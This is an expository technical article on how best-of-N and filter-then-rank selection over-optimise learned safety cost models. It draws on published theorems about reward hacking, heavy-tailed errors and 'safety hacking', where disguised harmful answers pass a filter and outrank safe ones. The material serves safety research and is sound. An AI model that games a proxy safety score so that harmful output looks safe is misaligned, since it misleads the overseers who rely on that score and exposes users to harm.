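# Over-optimising a learned safety cost model at inference time

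## How a learned cost score chooses which output a user sees

A language model samples its words from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers, some more harmful than others. Developers can use this variation at inference time, when the model is in use, without further training. The system draws several candidate answers from an unmodified language model (the reference model). A second model, called a *cost model*, estimates how harmful each candidate is and gives more harmful answers higher scores. The user sees only the candidate with the lowest score.

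A cost model's score is a learned proxy for harm. Selecting outputs by that score works as long as the score and the harm move together. Over-optimisation begins when improving the score further no longer reduces harm, or increases it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in models that score general quality and connected it with Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one once people make it a target. The stakes are slightly different with a cost model, because over-optimising it can make outputs less safe, less useful, or both.

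### How people's judgements become a cost score

The cost model in its present form comes from *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023). In RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a scorer learns to predict their preferences, and the language model then trains to score well. For *Safe RLHF*, crowdworkers ranked each pair separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They also labelled every answer safe or unsafe, with "safe" meaning that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories, among them hate speech, financial crime and self-harm.

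The helpfulness rankings train a *reward model*, in which a higher score means a more helpful answer. Its training loss for one pair is −log σ(R(better) − R(worse)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. The loss depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Adding ten to the reward of every answer to a prompt would leave it unchanged, so a reward of zero has no special meaning.

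The cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and the labels together. Call the answer that annotators judged more harmful *a* and the other *b*. The loss for the pair is

−log σ(C(a) − C(b)) − log σ(s(a)·C(a)) − log σ(s(b)·C(b)),

where C is the cost score and s is +1 for an answer labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled harmless. The part with C(a) − C(b) is the same kind of comparison as before. The parts with s shrink when harmful answers score above zero and harmless ones below it, and so they fix the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero. Dai and colleagues interpret this with an imaginary answer that lies exactly on the boundary and has a cost of 0: every label then amounts to one more comparison, against that answer.

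The sign of a cost score therefore predicts the label, but its size is harder to interpret. If two harmless answers have costs of −3 and −6, the gap predicts that annotators would pick the −3 answer as the more harmful one in roughly 95% of comparisons, since σ(3) is about 0.95. This does not mean the −3 answer would hurt anybody. The loss has no term for how much damage an answer would do, and a very low score can also arise because the answer is easy to classify, such as a flat refusal.

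Dai and colleagues found that training improved harmlessness much less when the cost was the raw output of a plain safety classifier than when it came from a model that combined both kinds of supervision. The combined model clearly captured some of what people judge harmful, since after three rounds of training against such models, the share of answers that crowdworkers marked harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45% on the evaluation prompts. But a unified version, trained on data from all three rounds, correctly predicted the safety label for 85.83% of test answers and the order of only 70.44% of test pairs. The annotators' agreement rate on safety was only 66.53%, so some of the errors probably come from ambiguity in the judgements rather than from the model.

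Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that rankings and labels conflict. A ranking forces one of two harmless answers to have the higher cost, and they argue that enough rankings can lift a harmless answer above zero. They count k(k − 1)/2 comparisons but only k labels for k answers to a prompt. In the loss as Dai and colleagues print it, however, each pair brings its own two label terms, so five answers give ten comparisons and twenty label terms. Suppose several harmless answers share a prompt and the highest-scoring one is at zero or above. Each comparison pushes its score up with a gradient of at most one half, while its label term from the same pair pushes the score down with a gradient of at least one half. A model that could set every score separately would end with all of them below zero.

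Real networks are not free in that way, and they do produce scores on the wrong side of zero. Pandit and colleagues report that the Safe RLHF cost model gave 0.80 to a harmless reply to a novelist, which suggested that a character without a lockpick call a locksmith or wait. They attribute the score to sensitivity to keywords, which seems the more likely explanation.

### Four rules for picking one answer

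*Best-of-N* means drawing N answers independently from the reference model, scoring them all and returning the best one under a given selection rule.

Reward-only selection returns the answer with the highest reward, and cost-only selection returns the one with the lowest cost. A compromise is to rank answers by reward minus λ times cost, where the cost weight λ sets how much reward the system will give up for a lower cost. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use this score for best-of-N in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* and choose λ with a small set of calibration prompts. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025) use an equivalent score as a baseline for their own method in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*.

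The remaining rule, filter-then-rank, discards every answer that fails a safety threshold, then returns the one with the highest reward among the rest. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) formalises this rule. Its safety score runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning safer answers, so an answer passes if its score reaches the threshold. With a cost model, the natural test is whether the cost is zero or less. If no answer passes, the system abstains, whereas the other rules always return an answer, even when every candidate is harmful.

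The rules can choose very different outputs. In an invented example, a traveller asks how pickpockets work, and the system samples three candidate answers. The first refuses, the second describes the usual distractions and how to guard against them, and the third explains how to steal wallets.

| Candidate | Reward | Cost | Reward − cost (λ = 1) | Cost at or below zero? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | −2 | −6 | 4 | yes |
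| Full harmless answer | 3 | −3 | 6 | yes |
| Harmful answer | 4 | 5 | −1 | no |

Reward-only selection returns the lesson in stealing. A harmful answer can have the highest reward in practice too, because Dai and colleagues asked annotators to judge helpfulness without regard to harm, and a thorough answer to a bad request counts as helpful on that scale. Cost-only selection returns the refusal. Filtering at zero removes the harmful answer, and the full harmless answer is the better of the two that remain. The weighted score with λ = 1 also picks the full harmless answer.

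The weighted rule selects the full answer only when λ is between 1/8 and 5/3. Below 1/8, the harmful answer wins because the penalty is too small to offset its one-point lead in reward. Above 5/3, the refusal wins because its three-point advantage in cost, multiplied by λ, outweighs the full answer's five-point lead in reward. The full answer and the refusal are both harmless, so the extra weight does not improve safety here. A filter can also be too strict. Moving its threshold from 0 to −4 would leave only the refusal.

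The rules also depend on different features of the cost score, so one cost model can be good enough for one rule and poor for another. Cost-only selection uses only the order of the candidates' scores, and filtering at zero uses only their signs. If the scores for a prompt were all two points too high, the weighted rule would choose the same answer, because every candidate's weighted score would fall by the same amount, but the filter would reject any answer whose correct score lay between −2 and 0. If the scores were all twice as large as they should be, the filter would not change, but the weighted rule would behave as though λ had been doubled.

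Filter-then-rank tests each answer, whereas Chittepu and colleagues choose λ to keep the *average* cost across prompts within a budget, as Dai and colleagues did in training. An average can hide a high-cost answer. For example, costs of −6 on one prompt and 5 on another average out below zero. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this problem "safety compensation".

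### Why N measures selection pressure

With one draw, the user gets whatever the reference model produced. With more draws, the scorer has more influence over which output the user sees. Suppose the reference model produces a certain kind of answer once in a hundred draws. That kind appears among 4 candidates about 4% of the time and among 256 candidates about 92% of the time. If such answers get extremely favourable scores, the user will usually see one when the number of candidates is large, whether the scores are right or wrong.

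The usual way to put a number on this pressure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the answers that selection returns and those of the reference model. It is the average, over the returned answers, of the logarithm of how much likelier selection has made each one. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* treats it as the measure of how much optimisation has taken place. For best-of-N the standard expression is

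log N − (N − 1)/N,

with natural logarithms. At N = 4 it gives 0.64, and at N = 256 it gives 4.55. In more familiar terms, selection makes a typical returned answer about 1.9 times likelier at N = 4 and about 95 times likelier at N = 256 (the typical value here being a geometric mean). The growth is slow, since doubling N adds at most 0.69.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the expression, which many papers treat as exact, is an upper bound. It is close to the true divergence when every answer is so improbable that the N draws are unlikely to include a repeat, which is a reasonable assumption for long answers. When repeats are common, it can be far too high. In their simplest example, the model has two equally likely answers, and the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, however large N becomes.

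Suppose a model answers a risky prompt with the same refusal sentence half of the time, and the cost model gives that sentence the lowest cost. Cost-only selection soon returns the refusal almost always, and the divergence levels off at 0.69, while the formula gives 4.55 at N = 256. A plot of harm against the formula would then overstate how far the answers had moved.

The formula leaves out two other sources of pressure: λ, and a filter that abstains when nothing passes. Without λ, the formula gives the same value at a given N for a system that ignores cost and one that selects almost entirely on cost. For the filter, OpenAI reports that taking the first sample that falls in a permitted set produces a divergence of minus the logarithm of the probability of falling in that set. If half of the reference model's answers pass, the filter produces a divergence of 0.69 before any ranking by reward,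 slightly more than best-of-4 does.

### Three claims that need separate evidence

Selecting answers for low cost scores lowers the average score of the answers returned more or less by construction, so a lower score is weak evidence that the answers are safer. An experiment therefore needs a *judge*, a model or person that rates the selected answers but takes no part in selecting them. Even with a judge, "over-optimisation" can refer to three different findings.

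Loss of tracking occurs when the cost score keeps improving but judged harm does not. In the pickpocket example, moving from the full harmless answer to the refusal lowers the cost from −3 to −6, even though there was no harm to remove. The score no longer measures anything of interest in that range, but the change puts nobody in more danger.

The claim that harm rises is stronger, because it requires answers selected under more pressure to be more harmful than those selected under less. If the example had a fourth candidate, a guide to stealing disguised as travel advice, and the cost model wrongly gave it −7, cost-only selection would return it instead of the refusal. The selected answer would then have a better score but be more harmful. Any claim that harm rises also has to state the baseline, since harm could go up between N = 16 and N = 256 and still be lower than in a single unselected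 answer. In that case, the sensible response is to stop at a smaller N and keep the cost model.

Answers can become less helpful without becoming more harmful, even when the cost model is perfectly accurate, because the least harmful answer is often one that hardly engages with the question. Dai and colleagues acknowledged that a refusal can count as safe and still be unhelpful. Ji and colleagues found something similar in their λ-weighted baselines, which they describe as "too safe on already safe answers", at the expense of reward. Getting the refusal instead of the advice about pickpockets is a different loss for the user from getting the lesson in theft, and it needs a different remedy.

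## Theory: picking the lowest score from an imperfect cost model

A cost model can be right on average and still underestimate the harm of the answer it scores lowest. Each candidate's score is its true harm plus an error, C = H + E. If the errors average zero over the reference model's answers and are independent of harm, a candidate picked at random has an average error of zero. But the lowest-scoring candidate in a batch tends to have a negative error, because an answer can score low through low harm or a negative error, and the lowest score usually reflects both.

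This does not depend on the shape of the error distribution. If everything else in the batch is fixed, lowering one candidate's error can only improve its chance of being selected. Selected candidates therefore tend to have lower errors than candidates in general, and their average error is below zero. If all the candidates are equally harmful, the one with the lowest error is selected, and its apparent advantage is entirely due to error.

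*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun et al., 2025) compares reward hacking to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value. Picking the lowest score from a cost model is more like awarding a building contract to the lowest bidder, who has often underestimated the work.

If the cost model's errors are independent of harm, lowering a candidate's harm never reduces its chance of being selected. The selected answer is therefore no more harmful on average than a single answer sampled without selection, however large the errors are. This does not guarantee that choosing from more candidates will keep reducing harm.

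The theorems below come from papers on maximising a reward, none of which states them for a cost model. The cost versions here replace highest reward with lowest cost, and more true reward with less harm.

### The Gaussian case

True harm is measured relative to the reference model's average, so a value of 0 does not mean "harmless". Let true harm and the error be independent, each with a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The score then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2.

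The lowest of 100 independent draws from a standard normal distribution lies on average 2.508 below the mean. The lowest of 100 cost scores is therefore about −√2 × 2.508 = −3.55. To find the harm behind that score, multiply it by the share of the score's variance that comes from harm:

E[H | C = c] = c · Var(H) / (Var(H) + Var(E)) = c/2.

Harm and error have the same distribution here, so each accounts for half of the sum on average. The selected answer has a true harm of about −1.77 and an error of about −1.77.

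| N | Score of selected answer | Its true harm | Harm if the cost model were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | −1.46 | −0.73 | −1.03 |
| 16 | −2.50 | −1.25 | −1.77 |
| 100 | −3.55 | −1.77 | −2.51 |
| 1,000 | −4.58 | −2.29 | −3.24 |

Half of the apparent gain is error in every row, yet harm keeps falling. The noise costs computing time, because the noisy model needs 100 candidates to do what a perfect one does with 16. Halving every score would make the scores honest and would not change a single selection. So an overstated score is no reason, taken alone, to select less hard. (These are averages. At N = 100, roughly one selected answer in a hundred would still be more harmful than the reference model's average.)

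With larger errors of the same kind, harm still falls with every increase in N, but by less. If the error variance is 9 instead of 1, only a tenth of the apparent gain is real, and harm at N = 100 is −0.79 instead of −1.77. If harm stops falling or starts to rise, the cause must be something other than the amount of noise.

### Errors with heavy tails

One such reason is the shape of the errors. In the Gaussian case, a score of −6 most likely comes from a harm of about −3 and an error of about −3, because two fairly rare events together are much more probable than a single event as extreme as −6 (the relative densities are e^−9 and e^−18). With *heavy-tailed* errors, the single extreme event is more probable. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−tx), and extreme sums of heavy-tailed quantities usually come from one enormous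 term.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved what this does to selection. Translated to cost, the theorem assumes that harm has a finite average and is independent of the error, and it puts two conditions on the tails:

- The errors on the low side are *subexponential*, a slightly stronger property than being heavy-tailed. The chance that two independent errors add up to less than −t approaches twice the chance that one error alone is below −t.
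- Very low harm is much rarer than a very low error. Formally, t^p · P(H < −t) / P(E < −t) goes to zero for some p > 1.

Then, as t grows, the average harm of answers that score below −t returns to the average harm of all the reference model's answers, so the benefit of selecting low-scoring answers disappears even though their scores keep improving.

Kwa and colleagues' theorem is about answers that pass an increasingly strict threshold, but it also applies to best-of-N. The answers that best-of-N returns are a weighted mixture of the answers that pass different thresholds, and as N grows, the weight moves to stricter thresholds. Harm can therefore fall at first and then rise back to its starting level, but it cannot rise above that level, by the argument above about independent errors.

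The second condition is easier to meet for harm than for quality in general, because the cost score can keep falling without limit after harm has reached its minimum.

The same paper has the opposite result for errors with much lighter tails. The tails are light enough if the chance of an error below −(t + 1), divided by the chance of one below −t, goes to zero as t grows, as it does for Gaussian errors. Selecting ever lower scores then reduces average harm without limit if harm has no lower limit. If harm does have a lower limit, the average approaches it.

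Heavy tails also weaken the Kullback–Leibler divergence as a safeguard. Kwa and colleagues construct language models with arbitrarily high average reward and arbitrarily small divergence from the reference model. They do this by raising the probability of rewards above some huge value t to about c/t, which adds roughly c to the average, however large t is, and changes almost nothing else about the answers. A small divergence therefore does not prove that a scorer's worst errors have had little influence.

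The evidence on real scorers is limited but mildly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two reward models, which had 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. They also scored 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model with the larger one. The scores of the Llama texts looked roughly normally distributed, as did the smaller model's scores for random tokens, but it was unclear whether the larger model's scores for random tokens were. An adversarial search found texts with higher rewards, but the best of them had a probability of around e^−1340 under the language model, so ordinary sampling would effectively never produce it.

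These measurements are of whole scores, and light-tailed scores suggest but don't prove that the errors are light-tailed. They also cover only high scores from reward models. With a cost model, the dangerous error is a very low score for a harmful answer, and the low tail of the distribution could look quite different.

### Errors that depend on harm

Gao and colleagues found over-optimisation in reward models, which needs explaining if reward models have light tails. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that real errors are not independent of quality. The same could easily be true of a cost model. In the example of the theft guide disguised as travel advice, the disguise causes the error, and mostly harmful answers are disguised.

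Simple correlation turns out to be a poor description of this problem. Suppose harm and error are jointly Gaussian, harm has variance 1, the error has standard deviation s, and their correlation is ρ. The average harm of an answer with score c is then

c · (1 + ρs) / (1 + s² + 2ρs).

Selection makes answers more harmful only if ρs is below −1. More harmful answers then get lower scores on average, so harm rises from the first extra sample. If ρs is above −1, harm keeps falling as N grows. A correlation of this kind cannot make harm fall and then rise. That happens only if the relation between error and harm differs between ordinary and extreme answers.

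A lower score can mean more harm on average, even when the cost model's error has a light tail and averages zero at every level of harm. Kwa and colleagues give an example in a footnote, restated here in terms of cost. Harm has a standard normal distribution. The cost model is exactly right about answers whose harm lies outside the range −1 to 1, and it adds a normal error with variance 4 for answers inside that range. An answer that scores −2 then has an average harm of about −0.9, while one that scores −4 has an average harm of only about −0.3. Answers with a harm of −4 are so rare that nearly all the answers with that score have middling harm and a large negative error.

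The footnote gives zero as the limit of average harm at extreme scores, which seems to be a mistake. Among the middling answers, those nearest to −1 need the smallest error to reach an extreme score, so they dominate in the limit and average harm approaches −1. The footnote's main point still holds, because harm does not keep falling as it would with independent errors. At the scores that matter in practice, the example is worse than the limit suggests, because a lower score can mean more harm.

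### When harm falls and then rises

It helps to replace scores with ranks. Let u be the share of the reference model's answers that the cost model scores as more harmful than a given answer, so the answer that looks safest has a u close to 1. All N candidates rank below u with probability u^N, which gives the winner's rank the density N·u^(N−1). If h(u) is the average true harm of answers at rank u, the selected answer's average harm is

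A(N) = ∫₀¹ h(u) · N·u^(N−1) du.

Everything about the cost model that matters for cost-only selection is now in the curve h.

In this invented example, harm ranges from 0 to 1. The cost model perfectly ranks the 99% of answers with the highest costs, and their harm is 1 − u. It wrongly scores the remaining 1% as extremely safe. In one version of the example, these answers are a random mixture with an average harm of 0.5, and in the other they are all disguised harmful answers with a harm of 1.

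| N | Harm if the misread 1% are a random mixture | Harm if the misread 1% are all harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| 16 | 0.13 | 0.21 |
| 100 | 0.32 | 0.64 |
| 256 | 0.46 | 0.92 |

In both columns, harm falls and then rises as N grows, with the minimum at N = 14 in the first version and at about N = 10 in the second. In the first, harm climbs back towards the level of an unselected answer, as it would with heavy-tailed independent errors, while in the second it rises well above that level. The cost model orders at least 98% of random pairs correctly in both versions, so it would score very well in an ordinary test.

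Khalaf and colleagues state a theorem about selection methods, including best-of-N, whose distributions shift steadily towards higher scores. They assume that every answer gets a distinct score and that the true reward is bounded. Under these assumptions, the average true reward either moves in one direction as N grows or has exactly one turning point. In cost terms, harm can always fall, fall and then rise, rise and then fall, or always rise. They call the theorem the inevitability of reward hacking, but the name overstates the result, because the theorem allows harm to keep falling.

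The theorem is too broad as stated. A counterexample is h(u) = 1 − 1.08256u + 1.92228u² − u³, which is bounded between 0 and 1. Average harm falls until N = 2, rises until N = 10 and then falls again, so it has two turning points, although the swings are tiny (about 0.01). The proof applies a result about a fixed function to a function that changes with N.

A narrower version does hold. Integrating by parts gives the slope of average harm as N grows:

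A′(N) = ∫₀¹ h′(u) · (−log u) · u^N du.

Only u^N depends on N, and as N grows it shifts weight towards the answers that look safest. The slope can change sign no more often than h′ does. So if harm first falls and then rises along the ranking, expected harm under best-of-N has at most one turning point. If the cost model is misleading in several places along the ranking, there may be more turning points.

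Khalaf and colleagues also try to predict how harm changes with N from the slopes of h at the two ends of the ranking. In cost terms, harm should fall and then rise as N grows if h is falling at u = 0 and rising at u = 1. The slope at u = 1 determines whether harm rises or falls at very large N. The slope at u = 0 is less informative because the turning point can lie below N = 1. For example, if h is lowest at u = 0.25, the first extra sample may already increase harm.

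### How fast the risk can grow with N

The curve h is usually unknown. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) asked what can be guaranteed when only the cost model's average error is known. In cost terms, harm and cost both lie between 0 and R. The error ε² is the mean squared difference between them over the reference model's answers to one prompt. *Regret* is how much more harmful the selected answer is, on average, than the answers of a *comparator*, an ideal model that gives less harmful answers.

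Regret also depends on *coverage*, a number C that measures how well the reference model covers the comparator's answers. C is the ratio of an answer's probability under the comparator to its probability under the reference model, averaged over the comparator's answers. If the comparator returns only fully harmless answers, and one in 50 of the reference model's answers is fully harmless, then C = 50. A large C means that good answers are hard to find by sampling.

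The main theorem for best-of-N requires N to be at least a constant times C·log(R/ε). Up to constant factors, it then bounds the regret by

R · C · log(R/ε) / N + √N · ε.

The first term is the risk of not finding a good answer, which shrinks as N grows. The second is the risk of over-optimisation. Best-of-N can make any answer at most N times more likely, so the mean squared error over the selected answers is at most N·ε², and the average error is at most √N·ε.

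Suppose harm runs from 0 to 1 and ε is 0.05. At N = 100 the second term is 0.5, half of the scale. This is possible even though the average error is small, because the errors can be concentrated in a few answers. An error of 0.5 in one answer out of a hundred, with no error in the rest, gives exactly ε = 0.05, and best-of-100 has a good chance of finding that answer.

As N increases, the first term shrinks and the second grows. If one in 50 draws is harmless, a companion theorem for evenly spread coverage replaces the first term with R·e^(−N/50). With all constants set to one and ε = 0.05, the bound is about 0.64 at N = 100, which is close to the lowest that any N gives. With ε = 0.005, it is about 0.09 at N = 200. A better cost model and a reference model that gives harmless answers more often would both lower the bound, and increasing N cannot replace either.

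Huang and colleagues also show that regret can be as large as the bound suggests. For any N and any ε up to 1/4, some combination of reference model, scorer and true reward gives regret of about √N·ε, apart from logarithmic factors. Even with the best N, the upper bound on regret for best-of-N shrinks only like ε^(2/3), while the lower bound for any method shrinks like ε. At ε = 0.001, these are 0.01 and 0.001, leaving out coverage and constants. A more cautious algorithm from the same paper reaches the lower bound.

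These are worst cases, and the worst case may differ for each N, so they do not imply that harm rises with N for a particular cost model. Harm does rise with N in the second version of the ranking example, but it never does when the errors are independent and Gaussian, however large the average error.

### Whether best-of-N is really suboptimal

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a more favourable conclusion about best-of-N by changing two measures. Adam Block is an author of both papers. The new paper replaces average true reward with the *win rate*, which in cost terms is how often the selected answer is less harmful than a fresh answer from the reference model, with ties counting half. It also replaces squared error with *pairwise error*, which is how often the cost model is wrong about which of two answers is worse.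 A tie in only the model's scores or only the true costs counts as half an error.

With a pairwise error of δ, their bound on the loss in win rate has the term N·δ·log(1/δ), plus a term for answers that the reference model gives too rarely. They then prove that no method that only samples and scores answers can guarantee a much smaller loss, so best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. The first term still grows with N, so over-optimisation remains possible, and neither paper's results justify using a large, untuned N.

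Sriraman and Block favour the new measures because people compare answers and never observe a numerical reward. Squared error also depends on the scale of the scores, which doesn't affect which answer is selected. They add that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, a well-tuned best-of-N mostly either gave better results than the more complicated algorithm or needed fewer samples.

The disagreement is about whether the size of a mistake matters. Win rate is often a sensible measure of general quality, but when used to measure harm it can hide the rare, severe failures that a safety team cares about. If a system's answers are slightly less rude than the reference model's 99% of the time and contain usable instructions for a weapon 1% of the time, its win rate is about 99%, because each weapon answer counts as one lost comparison, the same as a slightly ruder answer would.

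Sriraman and Block prove this limitation themselves. In cost terms, they construct a group of answers that all share the lowest cost score. The answers that the algorithm selects most often are a tiny part of this group and are far more harmful than the rest. The pairwise error stays tiny because few pairs involve those answers, but the average extra harm can be arbitrarily large if harm has no upper limit.

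Treating harm as yes or no avoids the issue if the scorer is also binary, because win rate and average harm then amount to the same measure. Sriraman and Block note that tuned best-of-N is optimal in that case under both analyses. But a cost model gives graded scores. If 10% of answers are harmful and the rest are equally harmless, 82% of random pairs are true ties. A graded score separates nearly all of them, and each separated tie counts as half an error. A model that never gives a harmful answer a lower cost than a harmless one would therefore still have a pairwise error of about 0.41 or more, which makes the bound useless even though selection would work perfectly.

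The guarantee would be weak for existing cost models in any case. The unified cost model of Dai and colleagues has a pairwise error of about 0.30 against the annotators' rankings. With that error and constants set to one, the first term passes 1, the largest possible loss, at N = 3. A weak guarantee does not mean the method will fail, but "optimal" here means only that no other method has a much better guarantee.

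### What the theorems leave to measurement

When answers are selected by cost alone, the outcome depends on the true harm of the answers with the very lowest scores. At N = 256, about 63% of selected answers come from the lowest-scoring 1/256 of the reference model's output. If annotators label 1,000 random answers to a prompt, only about four will be in that region, so overall accuracy on the sample gives almost no information about whether harm is rising or falling.

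The best N may also vary from prompt to prompt. An average over many prompts can hide this variation, since harm may still be falling on easy requests while it rises on those where disguised harmful answers are common. Huang and colleagues warn that it may be impossible to know where over-optimisation begins, especially for a single prompt.

Other selection rules need their own measurements. Under the weighted rule, the theorems apply to the combined score, so they limit the loss in the total (helpfulness minus λ times harm), which can improve even while harm gets worse. Filter-then-rank has separate theorems. For cost-only selection, the most direct test is to have a judge rate the selected responses at several values of N.

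## Theory: filtering by safety score, then ranking by reward

Filter-then-rank seems to avoid the problem with extreme cost scores. A filter at zero uses only the sign of the cost, so a wrongly extreme score gives a candidate no further advantage. Drawing more candidates doesn't loosen the filter either, because the filter tests each candidate separately.

Some evidence suggests that a safety score is needed only as a threshold. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) proposes "satisficing", Herbert Simon's term for settling for what is good enough, which here means maximising helpfulness while requiring only that harmlessness clears a threshold. In a test, GPT-4 judged over 90% of answers harmless among those with a harmlessness score of −12 or more, on a scale from −36 to 0. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Recovery in Reasoning Models Is Only a Few Early Steering Steps*,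 report a similar plateau for models that reason about images and text, with about 90% of responses safe above the threshold. Raising scores further therefore seems to gain little. But on these figures, nearly one accepted answer in ten was harmful, and under filter-then-rank the reward model decides which accepted answer the user sees.

### Contamination and amplification

Wachi and colleagues analysed this combination in August 2026. For a single prompt, the reference model's possible answers fall into three groups:

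- *A*: safe answers that the filter accepts
- *B*: unsafe answers that the filter accepts
- *C*: answers that the filter rejects

*Safety hacking* occurs when the system returns an answer from B; abstaining does not count. True safety is binary in this analysis, so a mild violation and a set of weapon instructions count the same. The definition doesn't require selection pressure, despite the name, so a single sample that slips past the filter also counts. The rate is therefore above zero even at N = 1 whenever B has nonzero probability, and what matters is how it changes as N grows.

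*Contamination* is the share of accepted answers that are unsafe, κ = P(B) / (P(A) + P(B)). *Amplification* is how much the reward ranking raises the probability of selecting an answer from B above κ.

A system that picks at random among the accepted candidates has contamination without amplification. For one prompt, its chance of returning an unsafe answer is

κ · (1 − (1 − q)^N),

where q is the chance that a single sample passes the filter. This rises to κ as abstentions become rare, and then it stops. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves the corresponding result for correct answers, whose rate levels off at the verifier's precision. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, had already made the point about computer programs that must pass unit tests. Drawing more programs cannot lower the chance that an accepted one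 is wrong, so accuracy has a ceiling at any budget.

Over a set of prompts, the unsafe share of returned answers can grow with N even without any ranking. Stroebl and colleagues observe that problems which need more attempts tend to be harder, and that wrong solutions to them are more likely to pass. In an invented safety example with two prompts, 90% of samples for the easy prompt pass the filter, and 1% of those are unsafe. For the hard prompt, only 1% of samples pass, and half of those are unsafe. At N = 1, almost every returned answer is to the easy prompt, and 1.5% of returned answers are unsafe. At N = 256, the system also answers the hard prompt 92% of the time, and 25% of returned answers are unsafe. Showing that the reward ranking causes a rising unsafe rate therefore requires a comparison with random choice among accepted answers at the same N.

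### How the ranking comes to favour unsafe answers

In the pickpocket example, suppose the cost model wrongly gave the lesson in stealing a cost of −1 instead of 5. The lesson would pass a filter at zero and then outrank the full harmless answer, with a reward of 4 against 3. This can happen even if the reward model is accurate, because it learned to score helpfulness regardless of harm. Wachi and colleagues mostly discuss errors in both models, but their main theorem depends only on the reward used for ranking, whether or not that reward is correct. If harmful answers really are more helpful on the scale that the reward model learned, a more accurate reward model could make safety hacking more common.

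The paper's Theorem 4.1 compares how often samples from the two accepted groups get high rewards. Let Ψ_A(t) be the probability that a sample belongs to A and has a reward above t, and let Ψ_B(t) be the same for B. These upper-tail probabilities depend on both how common each group is and how highly the reward model scores its samples.

Choose any reward level t. The system must return an unsafe answer if at least one candidate from B scores above t and no candidate from A does. The probability of that event takes two steps to work out:

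- In N independent draws, no candidate from A scores above t with probability (1 − Ψ_A(t))^N.
- Some of those cases have no candidate from B above t either. Because no answer is in both groups, this happens with probability (1 − Ψ_A(t) − Ψ_B(t))^N.

Subtracting leaves the cases in which only unsafe candidates score above t:

P(unsafe answer returned) ≥ (1 − Ψ_A(t))^N − (1 − Ψ_A(t) − Ψ_B(t))^N.

The bound holds for every t, so one can use whichever t makes it largest.

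The bound is simplest when some unsafe answers score above every safe accepted answer. If t is the highest reward in A, then Ψ_A(t) = 0. If 1% of samples are unsafe, accepted and above t, the bound becomes 1 − 0.99^N. The probability of returning an unsafe answer is then at least about 0.15 at N = 16, 0.63 at N = 100 and 0.99 at N = 500. The filter does not get worse as N grows, but the system has more chances to draw an unsafe answer that passes the filter and outranks every safe one.

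If one sample in a thousand is a safe accepted answer that also scores above t, the bound falls only to 0.57 at N = 100. At N = 1,000 it falls to 0.37, because the samples then probably include such an answer. The actual risk may not have fallen, however. A larger N requires a higher t, and the comparison then depends on whether safe or unsafe accepted answers are more common above it.

The same reasoning with the groups exchanged gives an upper bound. If at least one safe candidate scores above a level s and no unsafe one does, the system cannot return an unsafe answer, so

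P(unsafe answer returned) ≤ 1 − (1 − Ψ_B(s))^N + (1 − Ψ_A(s) − Ψ_B(s))^N.

With the numbers above (0.001 for safe answers, 0.01 for unsafe ones, N = 100), the upper bound is 0.96, so the two bounds leave a wide range. The upper bound is more useful when the safe group has the stronger tail. For example, if we expect five safe candidates but only 0.05 unsafe ones above some reward level, the chance of safety hacking is at most about 6%. In such cases, drawing more samples can make the system safer.

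A stricter filter can cause safety hacking. Suppose a disguised guide to stealing has a cost of −7 and a reward of 2. With a threshold of 0, the full harmless answer also passes and is selected because its reward is 3. With a threshold of −4, the full harmless answer fails, and the guide is selected because the refusal's reward is only −2. Tightening the filter usually removes unsafe answers, but it also removes helpful safe answers that would have outranked the unsafe ones it misses.

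### When failure becomes nearly certain

Theorem 4.2 gives a condition under which the probability of safety hacking approaches 1 as N grows. There must be a reward level t_N, which may change with N, such that

N · Ψ_A(t_N) → 0 and N · Ψ_B(t_N) → ∞.

N·Ψ_A(t_N) is the expected number of safe accepted candidates above the level, and N·Ψ_B(t_N) is the expected number of unsafe ones. The condition requires a level that almost no safe candidates reach but that more and more unsafe ones reach as N grows. A version for finite N is easier to use. If the expected number of safe candidates above some level is at most α < 1, and the expected number of unsafe ones is at least γ, the probability of safety hacking is at least (1 − α)(1 − e^(−γ)). For α = 0.1 and γ = 3, this bound is about 0.86.

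Even when the errors in both groups have light tails, what matters is which tail is longer. Light tails are therefore no reassurance here, although they can be for a single proxy, by the theorem of Kwa and colleagues. Wachi and colleagues prove that the condition holds if the reward errors in both groups have Gaussian tails, the errors for unsafe answers have an even slightly larger standard deviation, and the true rewards of accepted answers lie in a bounded range. *Best-of-Tails* (2026) makes a related argument that, when answers are ranked by reward without a safety filter, how well selection works depends on the distribution of the candidates' scores as well as on the reward model's accuracy.

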